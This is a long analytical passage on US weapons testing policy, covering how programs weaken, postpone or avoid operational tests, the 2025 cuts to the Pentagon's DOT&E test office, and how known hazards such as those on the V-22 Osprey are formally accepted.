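GAO accepted part of this and exempted ships, satellites and some other complex, expensive systems from its proposal for testing complete prototypes, because halting work on them during a test could be costly and disruptive. For most other weapons, it thought testing first would delay the start of production only briefly. In its view, long interruptions usually happened because testers found serious problems after production had begun.

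GAO also pointed out that keeping these production lines busy slowed work at other factories. In 1997 it examined 22 proven weapons and found that the Pentagon was buying 17 of them more slowly than planned, often because money was short. Those 17 would take an average of eight years longer to complete, and the slower pace had already added nearly $10 billion to their cost. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was increasing its orders for weapons that had not finished testing. Keeping skilled workers employed is at least as good a reason to build proven weapons as unproven ones.

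GAO could answer the argument from urgency by citing the Pentagon's own Under Secretary for acquisition, who said in 1992, after the Cold War, that replacing existing weapons was no longer as urgent. Many programs nevertheless continued to overlap production with testing. That answer is weaker today because the Pentagon again believes it must field weapons quickly. But starting production early does not guarantee early results. The F-35 program, for example, completed its original development more than a decade late.

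Whether to start early depends on how likely a bad test result is and how much waiting would cost. In the worked example, a buyer who starts early loses $3 billion if the test goes badly. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay costs less than $1.5 billion when the chance of a bad result is one in two, or less than $300 million when it is one in ten.

The right figure is the chance that the buyer would have chosen something else if the test results had come first, but no one has measured it. Only about one in ten of the delayed programs in DOT&E's 2014 study were canceled, but using that as the low figure would be circular. Buying before testing is finished itself makes cancellation rare, because by the time the results arrive it is often cheaper to continue. The right figure must be lower than the rate of "not suitable" findings, which was about half in recent years, because many unsuitable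 weapons are worth repairing.

In 1994, GAO asked Congress to require realistic testing before any low-rate production and to consider a firm limit on how many units could be bought at that stage, for example 10 percent of the planned total. Congress has not made 10 percent a firm limit.

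## Weakening, postponing or avoiding the test

When production starts early, a bad test result often arrives too late to stop a purchase. A program can also make a bad result less likely, or delay it for years, without falsifying data. Officials can propose easier test conditions, schedule the test for later, or buy through a process that does not legally require one, and their superiors can shrink the office that would have objected.

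Programs have an incentive to postpone hard tests, according to GAO's 2015 review of testing disputes, because the results may reveal shortfalls that bring unwanted scrutiny and call a program's future into question. But weakening, postponing or avoiding a test also saves time or money, and officials can defend the choice on those grounds. Outsiders can seldom prove that officials meant to hide something, but they can more easily establish what the buyer failed to learn.

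### The Bradley and the easier test

The Bradley Fighting Vehicle has an aluminum hull and carries infantry, a cannon, antitank missiles, fuel and a large stock of ammunition. The Army began fielding it in the early 1980s and eventually bought more than 6,000. Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer who worked on testing in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, feared that a hit from an antitank weapon would set off the fuel and ammunition and kill everyone on board. He wanted the Army to fire Soviet weapons at Bradleys loaded as they would be in combat.

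The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory fired a first series of shots in 1985, which Burton objected was too gentle. According to his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), the testers often left live ammunition out of the vehicle and picked aim points where a hit was unlikely to reach ammunition or fuel. Shooting at a vehicle without live ammunition shows the size of the hole and where the fragments fly, but not whether the ammunition would explode, which was the danger that worried Burton.

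The Army defended its method as sound engineering. Its engineers wanted controlled shots that would improve their computer models of damage, and a fire that burns out the vehicle destroys most of the evidence. The Army also already knew that a large antitank warhead could destroy a Bradley, because it had designed the armor mainly against bullets and shell fragments. Both points are fair, but the designers still needed to know how a loaded vehicle fails in order to decide where to store the ammunition and whether to line the interior against fragments.

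Burton was a party to this dispute, so his account of the Army's motives deserves some caution. Congress sided with him on the test method. The Army went on to fire at fully loaded Bradleys, and the live fire law that Congress passed in 1986, now section 4172, specifies a combat load of fuel and explosives because of this dispute. Burton retired the same year, after the Air Force ordered him to another post. Later Bradleys had heavier armor and a liner to catch fragments. The Army lost 20 Bradleys in the 1991 Gulf War, 17 of them to American fire, so the losses are poor evidence of how well the changes protected crews from the enemy.

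The more realistic test led to repairs, and the Army kept buying the vehicle. With an easier test, the Army would have had the same vehicles and less reason to change them.

Small departures from realism can hide a fault too. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) gives the example of the Javelin, a shoulder-fired antitank missile. DOT&E required troops to carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them. The carried missiles failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed external harness, which the Army then redesigned. If the testers had driven the missiles to the firing line, soldiers might have discovered the fault in combat.

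### The carrier *Gerald R. Ford* and the postponed test

CVN 78, the *Gerald R. Ford*, is the first of a new class of nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. In 2007 the Navy agreed with DOT&E to put it through a full ship shock trial, in which the Navy explodes a charge underwater at a chosen distance from the ship and checks the hull and equipment for damage. In 2011 the Navy decided to move the trial to the next carrier in the class, CVN 79, for technical, schedule and budget reasons.

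The Navy argued that the trial had become less necessary because it had lessons from trials of other ships and was shock-testing individual components. DOT&E reviewed the earlier trials and concluded that, even combined with component tests, they could not show whether the new class would survive.

The two sides also disagreed about the consequences of a delay. GAO reported that holding the trial on CVN 78 could set back the ship's first deployment by one to six months, at a time when the Navy had fewer than the 11 carriers the law requires. Moving the trial to CVN 79 would delay it by five to seven years, while shipyards built more carriers to the same design. DOT&E added that the fleet would be short of carriers for at least five years whatever happened to the trial.

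In May 2015 the Navy offered, as a compromise, to run the shock trial on CVN 78 after its first deployment. DOT&E rejected this because the crew might then take the ship into a war zone with faults that only the trial would have revealed.

Pentagon leaders sided with DOT&E that August and ordered the Navy to hold the trial before the ship deployed. The Navy tried again in 2018 to move the trial to CVN 79, and Pentagon leaders refused again. In the summer of 2021 the Navy set off three large charges near the *Ford*, and the ship left on its first deployment in October 2022.

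DOT&E won the argument, but by then much of the benefit of an early test was gone. The shipyard had launched CVN 79 in 2019, so any fix the trial suggested for that ship would have to be made with the hull already afloat. The trial was late mainly because construction problems and immature technology had delayed the *Ford* itself, as GAO had warned in 2015 that they might, and less because of the Navy's attempts to postpone it. Those problems also weakened the Navy's best argument, since a trial takes away little deployment time when the ship isn't ready to deploy.

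### Missile defense interceptors and the missing production decision

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is meant to protect the United States from a small attack by long-range missiles. Each interceptor is a rocket, launched from an underground silo, that carries a "kill vehicle" into space. The kill vehicle then destroys the incoming warhead by steering itself into it. In January 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld exempted the agency that develops the system from many of the Pentagon's usual requirements and acquisition rules. That December an intercept test failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket. Six days later President George W. Bush announced that he had ordered the first interceptors into service by 2004.

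The Army could not put the troop vehicle in the earlier example into full-rate production until its operational test was complete. The missile agency put the interceptors into silos in Alaska and California while the system was still formally in development, so they never reached the full-rate production decision that triggers this legal requirement. DOT&E continued to monitor the tests and report on them to Congress, but there was no production decision for it to delay.

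The test record divides into three periods:

| Period | Intercept attempts | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 8 | 5 |
| December 2004 to July 2013 | 8 | 3 |
| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 |

The count leaves out a 2007 attempt in which the target failed. It treats a 2019 test with two interceptors as one attempt.

The five early hits were weaker evidence than they seem, because those tests used a substitute rocket. In the first two attempts after deployment, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor did not leave its silo. An interceptor of the deployed type first hit a target in September 2006, more than two years after the first one was installed in Alaska.

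The agency then repeated the sequence with a newer kill vehicle. It began fielding the new version in 2008 and first tried to hit a target with it in January 2010. That test failed, as did a second in December, and the agency stopped deliveries. The newer version didn't hit a target until June 2014. GAO reported in 2013 that the cost of demonstrating and fixing it had grown from $236 million to more than $1.2 billion.

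Interceptors hit their targets in four recent tests in a row, after succeeding in about half of the first 16 attempts. If the chance of success were still one half, four straight hits would happen about 6 percent of the time. The system has probably improved, although four tests is a small number and the testers chose the conditions. For years DOT&E credited the system with only a limited ability to stop a few simple missiles, but it raised its assessment after the more demanding tests.

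Supporters of the 2002 decision can say that North Korea was developing such a missile and that the country previously had no defense against one. They can also point out that commanders may fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each has an even chance of hitting and the chances are independent, four interceptors stop the warhead about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). But the chances are not independent if the interceptors share a flaw, and four may then be little better than one. Investigators traced the miss of December 2010 to vibration that upset the kill vehicle's guidance unit, and every interceptor of that version had the same design. Testing finds shared flaws, so a buyer who skips it has less reason to rely on firing more shots.

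### Cutting the test office

In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel on acquisition law concluded that DOT&E was obstructing reform through unnecessary oversight and excessive reporting. In 1994 DOD asked Congress to reduce the office's scope and authority. Rodrigues opposed the changes in testimony that year, and GAO later said they addressed "perceived rather than documented problems". Congress did not adopt the changes.

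Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth achieved a similar result in 2025 without changing the statute. In a May 27 memorandum, he ordered the office to drop functions the law did not require, and he cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense reported that 106 of the 126 had been filled. The memorandum also ended contractor support within seven days and left the office with one post in the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the federal civil service, according to Military Times (2026).

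Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found that the office had redundant and nonessential functions, which did not help the Pentagon deploy the best systems quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year. In a speech that November on his wider overhaul of weapons buying, he gave a more general reason: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was arguing that waiting for a new weapon endangers troops more than receiving an imperfect one.

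#### GAO's review

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, is the main independent account of what followed. The auditors compared the office's staffing before and after the memorandum and interviewed its action officers, the staff who each follow particular weapon programs. Their figures for authorized civilian posts are:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
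| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All authorized posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The separate figures for May 2025 add up to only 89, perhaps because the table omits units that the office closed. The partial recovery by January 2026 went mostly to space and cyber. The land warfare group, which would monitor a successor to the Bradley, had five posts, down from 19.

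The office's oversight list also shrank. GAO counted between 237 and 266 programs on it in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, and 173 in 2025. POGO, using different counts, reported a drop from 251 to 152. Some programs were removed for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation, so not every removal means that a program avoided testing. GAO did not attribute the whole reduction to the loss of staff.

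Even with the shorter list, each employee had more to do. The office went from roughly two programs per authorized civilian post to nearly six, then to nearly four after the partial recovery. These posts include administrative staff, so each action officer's load was heavier than the ratios above. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on additional programs, programs in fields they did not know, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the fields in which the office lost expertise, and the loss mattered because jammers and warning receivers made up most of the troubled systems in GAO's 1994 survey.

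The action officers warned that these losses made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". DOT&E could not prevent the Pentagon from buying the F-35 with known faults, but it reported those faults to pilots, commanders and Congress, who would get no such warning about undocumented ones.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, manages the Pentagon's raw test data, and when its contract stopped, DOT&E's staff also lost access to the data for about two months. The office lost secure rooms for work on classified programs. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly equal to a two-star general, which helped them in arguments with the services' acquisition officials. More junior staff took over the deputy roles while keeping their other work.

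GAO found a risk, but it did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault that a fully staffed office would have caught. This is weak reassurance, because a weapon usually takes years to go from test planning to the field and a shortfall that nobody documents won't be reported. The expected saving is also uncertain. One unplanned repair program like the $400 million one for the F-22A would cost more than a year's savings, although the F-22A's problems arose while DOT&E had its full staff.

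#### The middle tier

The "middle tier of acquisition" is a faster purchasing route for prototypes and quick fielding. Programs on it are meant to finish within five years and are exempt from many ordinary requirements. DOT&E must oversee every major program on the traditional route, but the law does not specifically require it to oversee those in the middle tier. It can add them, and in fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to oversee more of them. In February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of about 110 middle-tier programs.

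The service that buys a weapon may still test it when it is off the list, but without outside approval of the test plan or an independent report. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live fire testing requirements, though GAO did not report that any service had done so. The Pentagon's rules do little to prevent it. GAO had found in December 2025 that test policies for the middle tier and for major programs largely lacked good practices such as involving testers early.

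#### The response in Congress

Congress had already amended the law in December 2025 to require an adequate budget request for DOT&E. It also directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not reported as of May 2026. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) on August 12, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They asked what analysis the $300 million estimate was based on, and whether the services or defense companies had helped choose which programs to drop from the oversight list.

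GAO made no formal recommendations but raised three matters for lawmakers: whether to require oversight of middle-tier and classified programs, whether DOT&E has enough say over its staffing and senior posts, and whether DOD should have its own store of test data and more secure workspace for DOT&E. The bills for fiscal 2027 took up little of this. The committee version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains a section on DOT&E's deputy directors and provides for a test and evaluation "repository". The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes this repository as a directory of test sites, which would not replace the data that DOT&E lost for two months.

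The U.S. Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026) would revise an existing requirement for an alternative test pathway for designated programs. Neither the Senate bill nor its House counterpart, as it left committee, listed a research or testing provision on DOT&E's oversight of the middle tier. The Senate committee approved its bill in June by 18 votes to 9, and the House later amended its own on the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

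One provision of the House bill would bar student pilots from flying the Air Force's new T-7 trainer until the Secretary of the Air Force certifies that the service has fully tested the aircraft's flight limits, corrected the flight control problems that testing revealed, and resolved the faults in its ground training system. By requiring repairs, the provision would go further than general testing laws such as Section 4171, which requires only a completed test and a report, but it would apply to only one aircraft and one group of users.

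### What an independent tester changes

Hegseth's cuts to DOT&E matter because the office improved the tests, as GAO found both times it examined the office's influence.

For its 1997 study, GAO followed the testing of 13 systems. For at least eight of them, DOT&E obtained more testing than the service had proposed. The Air Force, for example, saw no need to drop a large force of paratroopers from C-17 transports before the full-rate decision, but DOT&E insisted on it. The tests showed that when the aircraft flew in close formation, turbulence behind them could make parachutes swing or collapse, which could kill the jumpers. When GAO published its study, the Army still had not approved mass drops from C-17s flying in close formation.

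In at least five of the 13 cases, DOT&E also reached different conclusions from the service's testers, often less favorable ones. GAO attributed the office's effectiveness to its independence and its right to report directly to Congress. There is no comparison group to show what would have happened without DOT&E, and GAO had defended the office in Congress three years earlier. But nearly all of the services' own test commanders, who were subject to DOT&E's demands, supported an independent office. Their staff told GAO that DOT&E's backing made it easier to take positions unpopular with the program offices.

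The 2015 review supports the same conclusion. GAO drew its ten cases from disputed programs that the services had named, so the sample should have favored the services' complaints, yet DOT&E's concerns proved valid in all ten. Most of the disputes had been resolved in DOT&E's favor or were likely to be, usually at limited cost to the program.

Nearly all of these disputes were about how to test. Five of the ten programs had disputes about performance requirements, which DOT&E sometimes considered a poor measure of success in combat. Other disputes concerned the choice of enemy threats, the equipment needed for the test, or live-fire testing. In two cases, program officials complained that DOT&E's reports obscured that their systems had met the requirements. DOT&E answered that it had reported those results clearly but also had a duty to describe a system's limitations.

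The services had a reasonable complaint about cost. DOT&E wanted the Navy to test the radar and combat system of a new destroyer by firing missiles at an unmanned ship, because some of the targets were too dangerous to fly at a crewed ship. Early estimates put the extra cost at $320 million to $470 million, although the Navy might recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. The Navy preferred a cheaper combination of limited firings, land-based tests and modeling. Operational testing usually costs less than this. DOT&E calculated in 2011 that it added about 1 percent to the cost of 78 recent programs.

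The office rarely uses its power to block a test plan. From fiscal 2010 to 2014 it approved 620 master plans and operational test plans and rejected 14. Rejection is most useful as a threat, because a service that expects the office to reject an easy test will propose a harder one. The threat depends on the office having staff who understand the weapon well enough to notice that a plan is too easy.

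A better test did not stop the purchases. GAO's 1997 study lists three systems that went into full-rate production although DOT&E had not found them both effective and suitable. Two of them were the C-17 and Joint STARS, an aircraft with a radar that tracks vehicles on the ground. Joint STARS had demonstrated 18 of the 71 performance criteria in its test.

The third was the M1A2 tank. DOT&E judged it unsafe after its 1993 test because the turret moved without a command, hot surfaces burned the crew and the heavy machine gun could fire by accident. The Army's testers disputed the finding that the tank was unsuitable, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production. But the Secretary of Defense, at DOT&E's urging, required a follow-on test that the Army had called unnecessary. When the Army held it in 1995, turrets again moved on their own, and the testers suspended it. The Army changed the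 design and resumed the test in July 1996, and the testers saw none of the safety problems.

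## Keeping a system in service with a known hazard

Engineers cannot remove every hazard from a weapon, and removing some would take years. The Pentagon therefore has a procedure called risk acceptance, in which a named official signs a decision to operate a system despite a known hazard. This procedure is separate from the operational test and continues for as long as the system is in service. It lets the Navy report both that an aircraft has a dozen unresolved hazards that are serious and potentially fatal, and that the aircraft is airworthy.

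### How a hazard becomes acceptable

Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, engineers list a system's hazards and rate each one for severity and probability. A hazard is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. A "critical" hazard could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A "marginal" hazard could cause lost workdays or cost at least $100,000, and anything less is "negligible." These definitions come from the 2012 text, which DOD amended in September 2023, according to AcqNotes.

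Probability runs from A, "frequent", to E, "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Level F is for hazards that engineers have eliminated. The two ratings make a code such as 1D, and a matrix converts the code into a level of risk:

| Severity | A or B (frequent or probable) | C (occasional) | D (remote) | E (improbable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (catastrophic) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
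| 2 (critical) | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3 (marginal) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4 (negligible) | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The level of risk determines which official must sign for it, according to a Pentagon instruction quoted in slides from NDIA, a defense industry association. The service's acquisition executive, its most senior purchasing official, signs for High risks; a program executive officer, who supervises a group of related programs, signs for Serious risks; and the program manager signs for Medium and Low risks. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the troops who will use the system must also formally agree. Since March 2007, the official has had to sign before anyone faces the hazard.

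The standard sets no maximum acceptable risk. It defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official is "willing to accept without additional mitigation", so the acquisition executive can accept even a risk rated High. Like the statutes on operational testing, it specifies who must decide and leaves the decision to them.

Before anyone accepts the risk, engineers should try to design the hazard out. If they can't, the standard lists weaker remedies, from most to least effective: a design change that makes an accident less likely or less severe, a safety device, a warning device, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. It advises against relying on that last group alone when a hazard could be catastrophic or critical.

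### A brake fire in the matrix

Suppose the brakes of the Army's hypothetical troop vehicle can catch fire on long descents. A fire could kill a soldier, so the severity is "catastrophic". If the engineers expect a fire at some point in a vehicle's life, the probability is "occasional" and the risk code is 1C. That code means the risk is High, and the Army's acquisition executive must sign to accept it.

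The program office then leaves the brakes unchanged but teaches drivers to descend in low gear, and the engineers lower their estimate to "remote", meaning that a fire is unlikely but possible in a vehicle's life. The code changes to 1D and the risk to Serious, so a program executive officer can sign. If the engineers later conclude, with the brakes still unchanged, that the chance is below one in a million, the code changes to 1E and the risk to Medium. The program manager can then sign without the formal agreement of the troops' representative.

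This arrangement makes sense if the estimates are right, because senior officials should spend their time on the most likely disasters. But the program manager's own office oversees the assessment, and if the estimate is lower, the office doesn't have to persuade a superior. Tests can rarely show that an estimate is too low. A test of *n* hours without an accident shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Testers would need about three million hours without an accident to rule out a rate above one in a million per hour.

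The V-22 Osprey fleet has flown a little over 600,000 hours since entering service in 2007, according to the V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026). That is too few hours to measure the smallest probabilities directly, so engineers have to estimate them from design analysis and data on individual parts.

### A hazard controlled by training

The Osprey takes off and lands like a helicopter but tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. Bell and Boeing build it, and the Marine Corps wanted 360 to replace helicopters dating from the 1960s. The Pentagon approved low-rate production in April 1997.

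A helicopter that descends fast with little forward speed can enter vortex ring state, in which it sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. Adding power makes the loss worse. The Osprey's two rotors are at its wingtips, so one can lose lift while the other keeps it, and the aircraft then rolls.

In 1995 the program's safety engineers recorded the loss of lift as a hazard, rated it 1D and listed one control, "Training". They did not mention the roll in the record, according to the 2001 report of the Panel to Review the V-22 Program. The Secretary of Defense appointed the four-member panel after two fatal crashes.

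Flight tests might have revealed the roll. But the program cut the relevant tests from 103 flight conditions to 49 to save time and money, and flew only 33 of those, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001). The 16 it skipped were at high weights and at speeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots. At 40 knots, the test pilots' fastest descent was 1,600 feet a minute.

### The operational evaluation of 2000

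The Navy started the Osprey's operational evaluation in November 1999, before the aircraft was ready. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Aircraft* (2000), the program executive officer certified the aircraft as ready while asking for waivers, because it could not meet all of its requirements. In September 1999 the Navy's director of air warfare temporarily waived 22 major deficiencies, so the program could correct and test them later. He also waived 24 lesser ones, which the program would correct only if it received more money.

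As a result, the evaluation did not cover flight in icing conditions or air combat maneuvers. The aircraft lacked crashworthy auxiliary fuel tanks, a system to warn of collision with the ground, and a defensive weapon. The Navy told the Department of Defense Inspector General that none of the waived deficiencies was major, although its own test team had called them major. It agreed to write a plan for correcting them. The auditors noted that the Navy expected to build about 66 aircraft in full-rate production before it finished testing the corrections in 2004.

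On the night of April 8, 2000, two Ospreys carrying Marines approached an airfield at Marana, Arizona, as part of the evaluation. The second aircraft fell behind the lead aircraft and then overshot. It was descending at more than 2,000 feet a minute while flying at about 40 knots when it rolled over and hit the ground upside down, killing all 19 Marines on board.

The pilots had exceeded a limit in the flight manual, which warned against descending faster than 800 feet a minute at speeds below 40 knots. But the manual gave that warning under the wrong heading and did not explain vortex ring state. The panel doubted that the pilots had understood the danger. It also suggested that test managers ask whether a test needs troops aboard.

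The Navy completed the evaluation in July. The Osprey met all 13 of its key performance requirements, including those for range, speed and payload. But it averaged 0.6 flight hours between failures, against a requirement of 1.4, and needed 18.6 hours of maintenance labor per flight hour, against a limit of 11. Dady's *MV-22 Deemed Operationally Effective, Suitable* reports that in October the Navy's operational testers judged it effective, and suitable for operations from land. In November DOT&E judged it effective but not suitable.

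DOT&E and the Navy also disagreed about how dangerous the failures were. DOT&E listed 724 component failures during the evaluation and marked 177 as having "safety implications". The Navy's safety manager reviewed them and found no new hazards. About 15 related to hazards already in the program's records, all of which the program rated as medium risks. The panel largely agreed with him and recommended that DOT&E use the standard risk codes.

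The Navy had a point, since an official cannot tell from a long list of leaks and broken fasteners which ones could bring down an aircraft. But a hazard can be recorded and still not be controlled. On December 11, 2000, an Osprey crashed in North Carolina, killing all four Marines on board. A wire had rubbed through a hydraulic line at a spot mechanics could not inspect. When the pilot repeatedly pressed the reset button, as the manual instructed, a software fault made the aircraft uncontrollable. Boeing had never tested the software with that hydraulic failure.

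A similar line had failed during the evaluation in February. That crew had just taken off. They landed immediately on the same runway and had no time to press the reset button. Mechanics replaced the line, and the aircraft returned to service.

### The pause and the second test

The Navy postponed the decision on full-rate production, which was due in December 2000. The panel gives two accounts of why. In one, the Navy's acquisition executive postponed it before the second crash because of the poor reliability results. In the other, the Marine Corps asked for the delay after that crash. It is therefore hard to say how much effect DOT&E's finding would have had without the deaths in December.

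The four-member panel reported in 2001 that the Osprey was clearly too unreliable for ordinary units to fly. It still recommended continuing the program, with production cut to the lowest rate that would keep the factories open and the savings spent on fixing the design. The panel found no fundamental flaw in the tiltrotor concept and no existing aircraft that could do the same job. It also argued that stopping a partly finished program usually replaces known problems with unknown ones. A retired Marine general chaired the panel, and the Marines badly wanted the aircraft, but the panel said officials should ignore the money already spent and did not base its argument on it. The argument depended on testers having found the important problems, so the panel asked for more tests of fast descents and a review of the flight control software before the aircraft flew again.

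The Osprey fleet stayed on the ground for more than 17 months, until one aircraft flew again on May 29, 2002. Testers then completed each block of tests before starting the next (DOT&E, 2004). After checking the flight software, test pilots deliberately explored vortex ring state. Engineers also redesigned the engine housings, where the hydraulic lines had chafed.

In September 2005, DOT&E (2005) reported that the conditions for vortex ring state were now "well defined and avoidable", and that crews had completed all their missions without entering them. The office found the Osprey effective, suitable, and survivable against a medium threat. The Pentagon approved full-rate production on September 28, according to DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft* (2005). The defensive weapon, one of the items the Navy had waived in 1999, still needed work.

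The Osprey got more scrutiny than most weapons in its position. The Navy postponed full-rate production for nearly five years and changed the design, and the aircraft passed a second test. The Navy kept buying Ospreys at a low rate in the meantime.

### Old risks and new accidents

Four Osprey accidents killed 20 service members between March 2022 and November 2023. Two of the accidents resulted from drive-system hazards that the program had known about for more than a decade.

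The first hazard was in the clutch between each engine and its rotor gearbox. The clutch could slip and then suddenly grip again, sending a jolt through the drive system. This caused the crash that killed five Marines in California in June 2022. According to the aviation news service The Air Current (2025), a review of the Osprey by the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which buys the Navy's aircraft, found that crews first experienced the problem in 2010 and that the program rated it 1D. The program redesigned the clutch and changed its procedures, but it did not fully understand the failure. It did not limit how many hours the part could fly before replacement until 2023.

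The second hazard was small impurities in the gears' steel, which can start cracks. A cracked gear probably caused the crash off Japan in November 2023 that killed all eight people on board. NAVAIR had known of the risk for over a decade. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, wrote after the crash that the program had not adequately communicated its safety assessments to the services, according to The Air Current's *Flawed metal & failed communication*. Until the crash, pilots had considerable discretion over how to respond when a sensor detected metal chips in the gearbox oil. MIL-STD-882E requires a user representative to agree before anyone accepts a Serious risk, but that agreement does little to help pilots who don't know about the hazard.

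NAVAIR ordered its review in September 2023 and released it on December 12, 2025, the same day GAO released *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). Both reports found that the program had left known risks unresolved for years. GAO counted 28 unresolved risks specific to the Osprey, with a median age of about nine years. Seventeen had been unresolved for between six and 14 years. GAO's Moldafsky gave some of the causes in testimony to Congress (*Osprey Aircraft*, 2026): engineering solutions were difficult, funding priorities shifted, and no one regularly reviewed the plans and deadlines.

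Twelve of the Osprey's unresolved risks were coded 1D, more than for any other Navy aircraft. The F-35 had more potentially catastrophic risks in total, but only two of them were 1D. Six of the Osprey's twelve had already led to 74 in-flight incidents, including three catastrophic ones.

NAVAIR treats a 1D hazard as one that will cause a catastrophe at least once per million flight hours. Twelve such hazards would together cause at least 12 catastrophes per million hours, or about one every two to three years at the fleet's average rate of flying. The fleet has had three catastrophes in 600,000 hours, where the ratings imply at least seven, so some ratings may be pessimistic or some precautions may be working. Still, the matrix rates each hazard separately, and officials can accept twelve Serious risks one at a time without anyone accepting the combined risk. In 2001 the panel recommended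 a consistent way to measure overall risk, but the 2025 review found that NAVAIR still did not regularly reassess how an aircraft's risks add up.

The same risk code can also cover very different failure rates. The program is replacing the gears with ones made from cleaner steel, which it expects to reduce failures from impurities by 85 percent. According to an internal assessment of December 2024, even with the new gears, catastrophic failures would not fall below one per million flight hours. The rate with the old gears must therefore have been at least 1/0.15, or about 6.7, per million. A program executive officer can accept the risk at either rate, because both are coded 1D.

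### Repairs and restrictions in 2026

NAVAIR (2025) reaffirmed that the Osprey was airworthy "under established controls" and issued 32 recommendations. One control limits how far crews may fly from a safe landing zone, and World War Wings' *Why the V-22 Osprey's Most Dangerous Risks Are Still Unfixed* gives the limit as 30 minutes. Aircraft with newer gears of the old type face further restrictions, because most failures from impurities happen early in a gear's life.

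The program office planned to start receiving gearboxes with a full set of the new gears in January 2026 and had begun installing vibration sensors to detect gearbox trouble early. The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) reports that the whole fleet will not have the new gears until 2033 or the redesigned clutch assembly until 2034, which is 24 years after crews first experienced the clutch problem.

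The V-22 Joint Program Office said in 2026 that it had eliminated 29 catastrophic risks since 2006 and completed 176 safety-related hardware changes, with 56 more under way. A count of unresolved risks leaves out this progress. DOD agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, including one to name who is responsible for resolving known risks, but all five were still open in July 2026.

### Is it reasonable to keep flying?

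Defenders of the Osprey say it is no more dangerous than other military aircraft. Laird (2025) argues in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* that its long-run accident record is near the middle for US military aviation, and that the larger problem is poor funding, training and maintenance across many fleets.

GAO's figures partly support this for the Marine Corps, which has 348 of the 429 Ospreys. Its version was among the ten worst of 21 Navy Department aircraft in nine of ten years, though that could still be near the middle. But the Air Force version had the highest rate of serious accidents among 37 Air Force aircraft types in five of nine years.

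| Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Fiscal 2015–2022 | Fiscal 2023–2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps Osprey | 8.58 | 13.93 | 62% |
| Air Force Osprey | 50.58 | 88.74 | 75% |

Serious accidents here include deaths, but also cases of $600,000 in damage with no one hurt. The recent figures come from only 18 accidents. About 11 would have been expected at the earlier rates, and 18 or more would then occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, so the increase is probably real. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also reports that the Osprey's most serious accidents did not level off as the aircraft aged, whereas those of other types did.

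The Air Force rate is about six times the Marine Corps rate, although the airframes are similar. Something other than the basic design must explain much of that gap, perhaps the Air Force's special operations missions or its small fleet. This supports Laird's emphasis on how the services fly and maintain the aircraft. GAO's tally of reported causes also supports it. Of 242 causes, 138 were human errors during operations and 73 were part failures. But human errors and part failures often combine, as when a crew has to respond to a gearbox warning without information the engineers have.

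The better argument for continued use is that the services have no substitute for the Osprey. The Marines retired the helicopters it replaced, and no other aircraft in service combines its range and speed with vertical landing. Grounding it until 2034, when the last new clutch is due to be installed, would leave the Marines without their main troop transport. The program office can also point to 111 operational deployments.

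This argument justifies flying the aircraft during repairs, but it does not justify slow repairs. If anything, it makes them more urgent, because crews will have to fly the Osprey whatever its faults, and the services expect to keep it for more than 30 years. The delay let the clutch jolts continue until the program limited the part's service life in 2023, the year after the California crash. Replacing a part early is far cheaper than redesigning it, and the program might have started early replacement years before if it had studied the failure more closely.

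### Ajax and the British safety system

Britain's Ajax is a tracked reconnaissance vehicle that General Dynamics assembles in Wales. The Ministry of Defence ordered 589, including variants, under a £5.5 billion contract. Britain has no equivalent of DOT&E that reports to Parliament. Its safety rules require managers to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. On paper this is stricter than the American standard, which lets officials stop at whatever level of risk they will accept.

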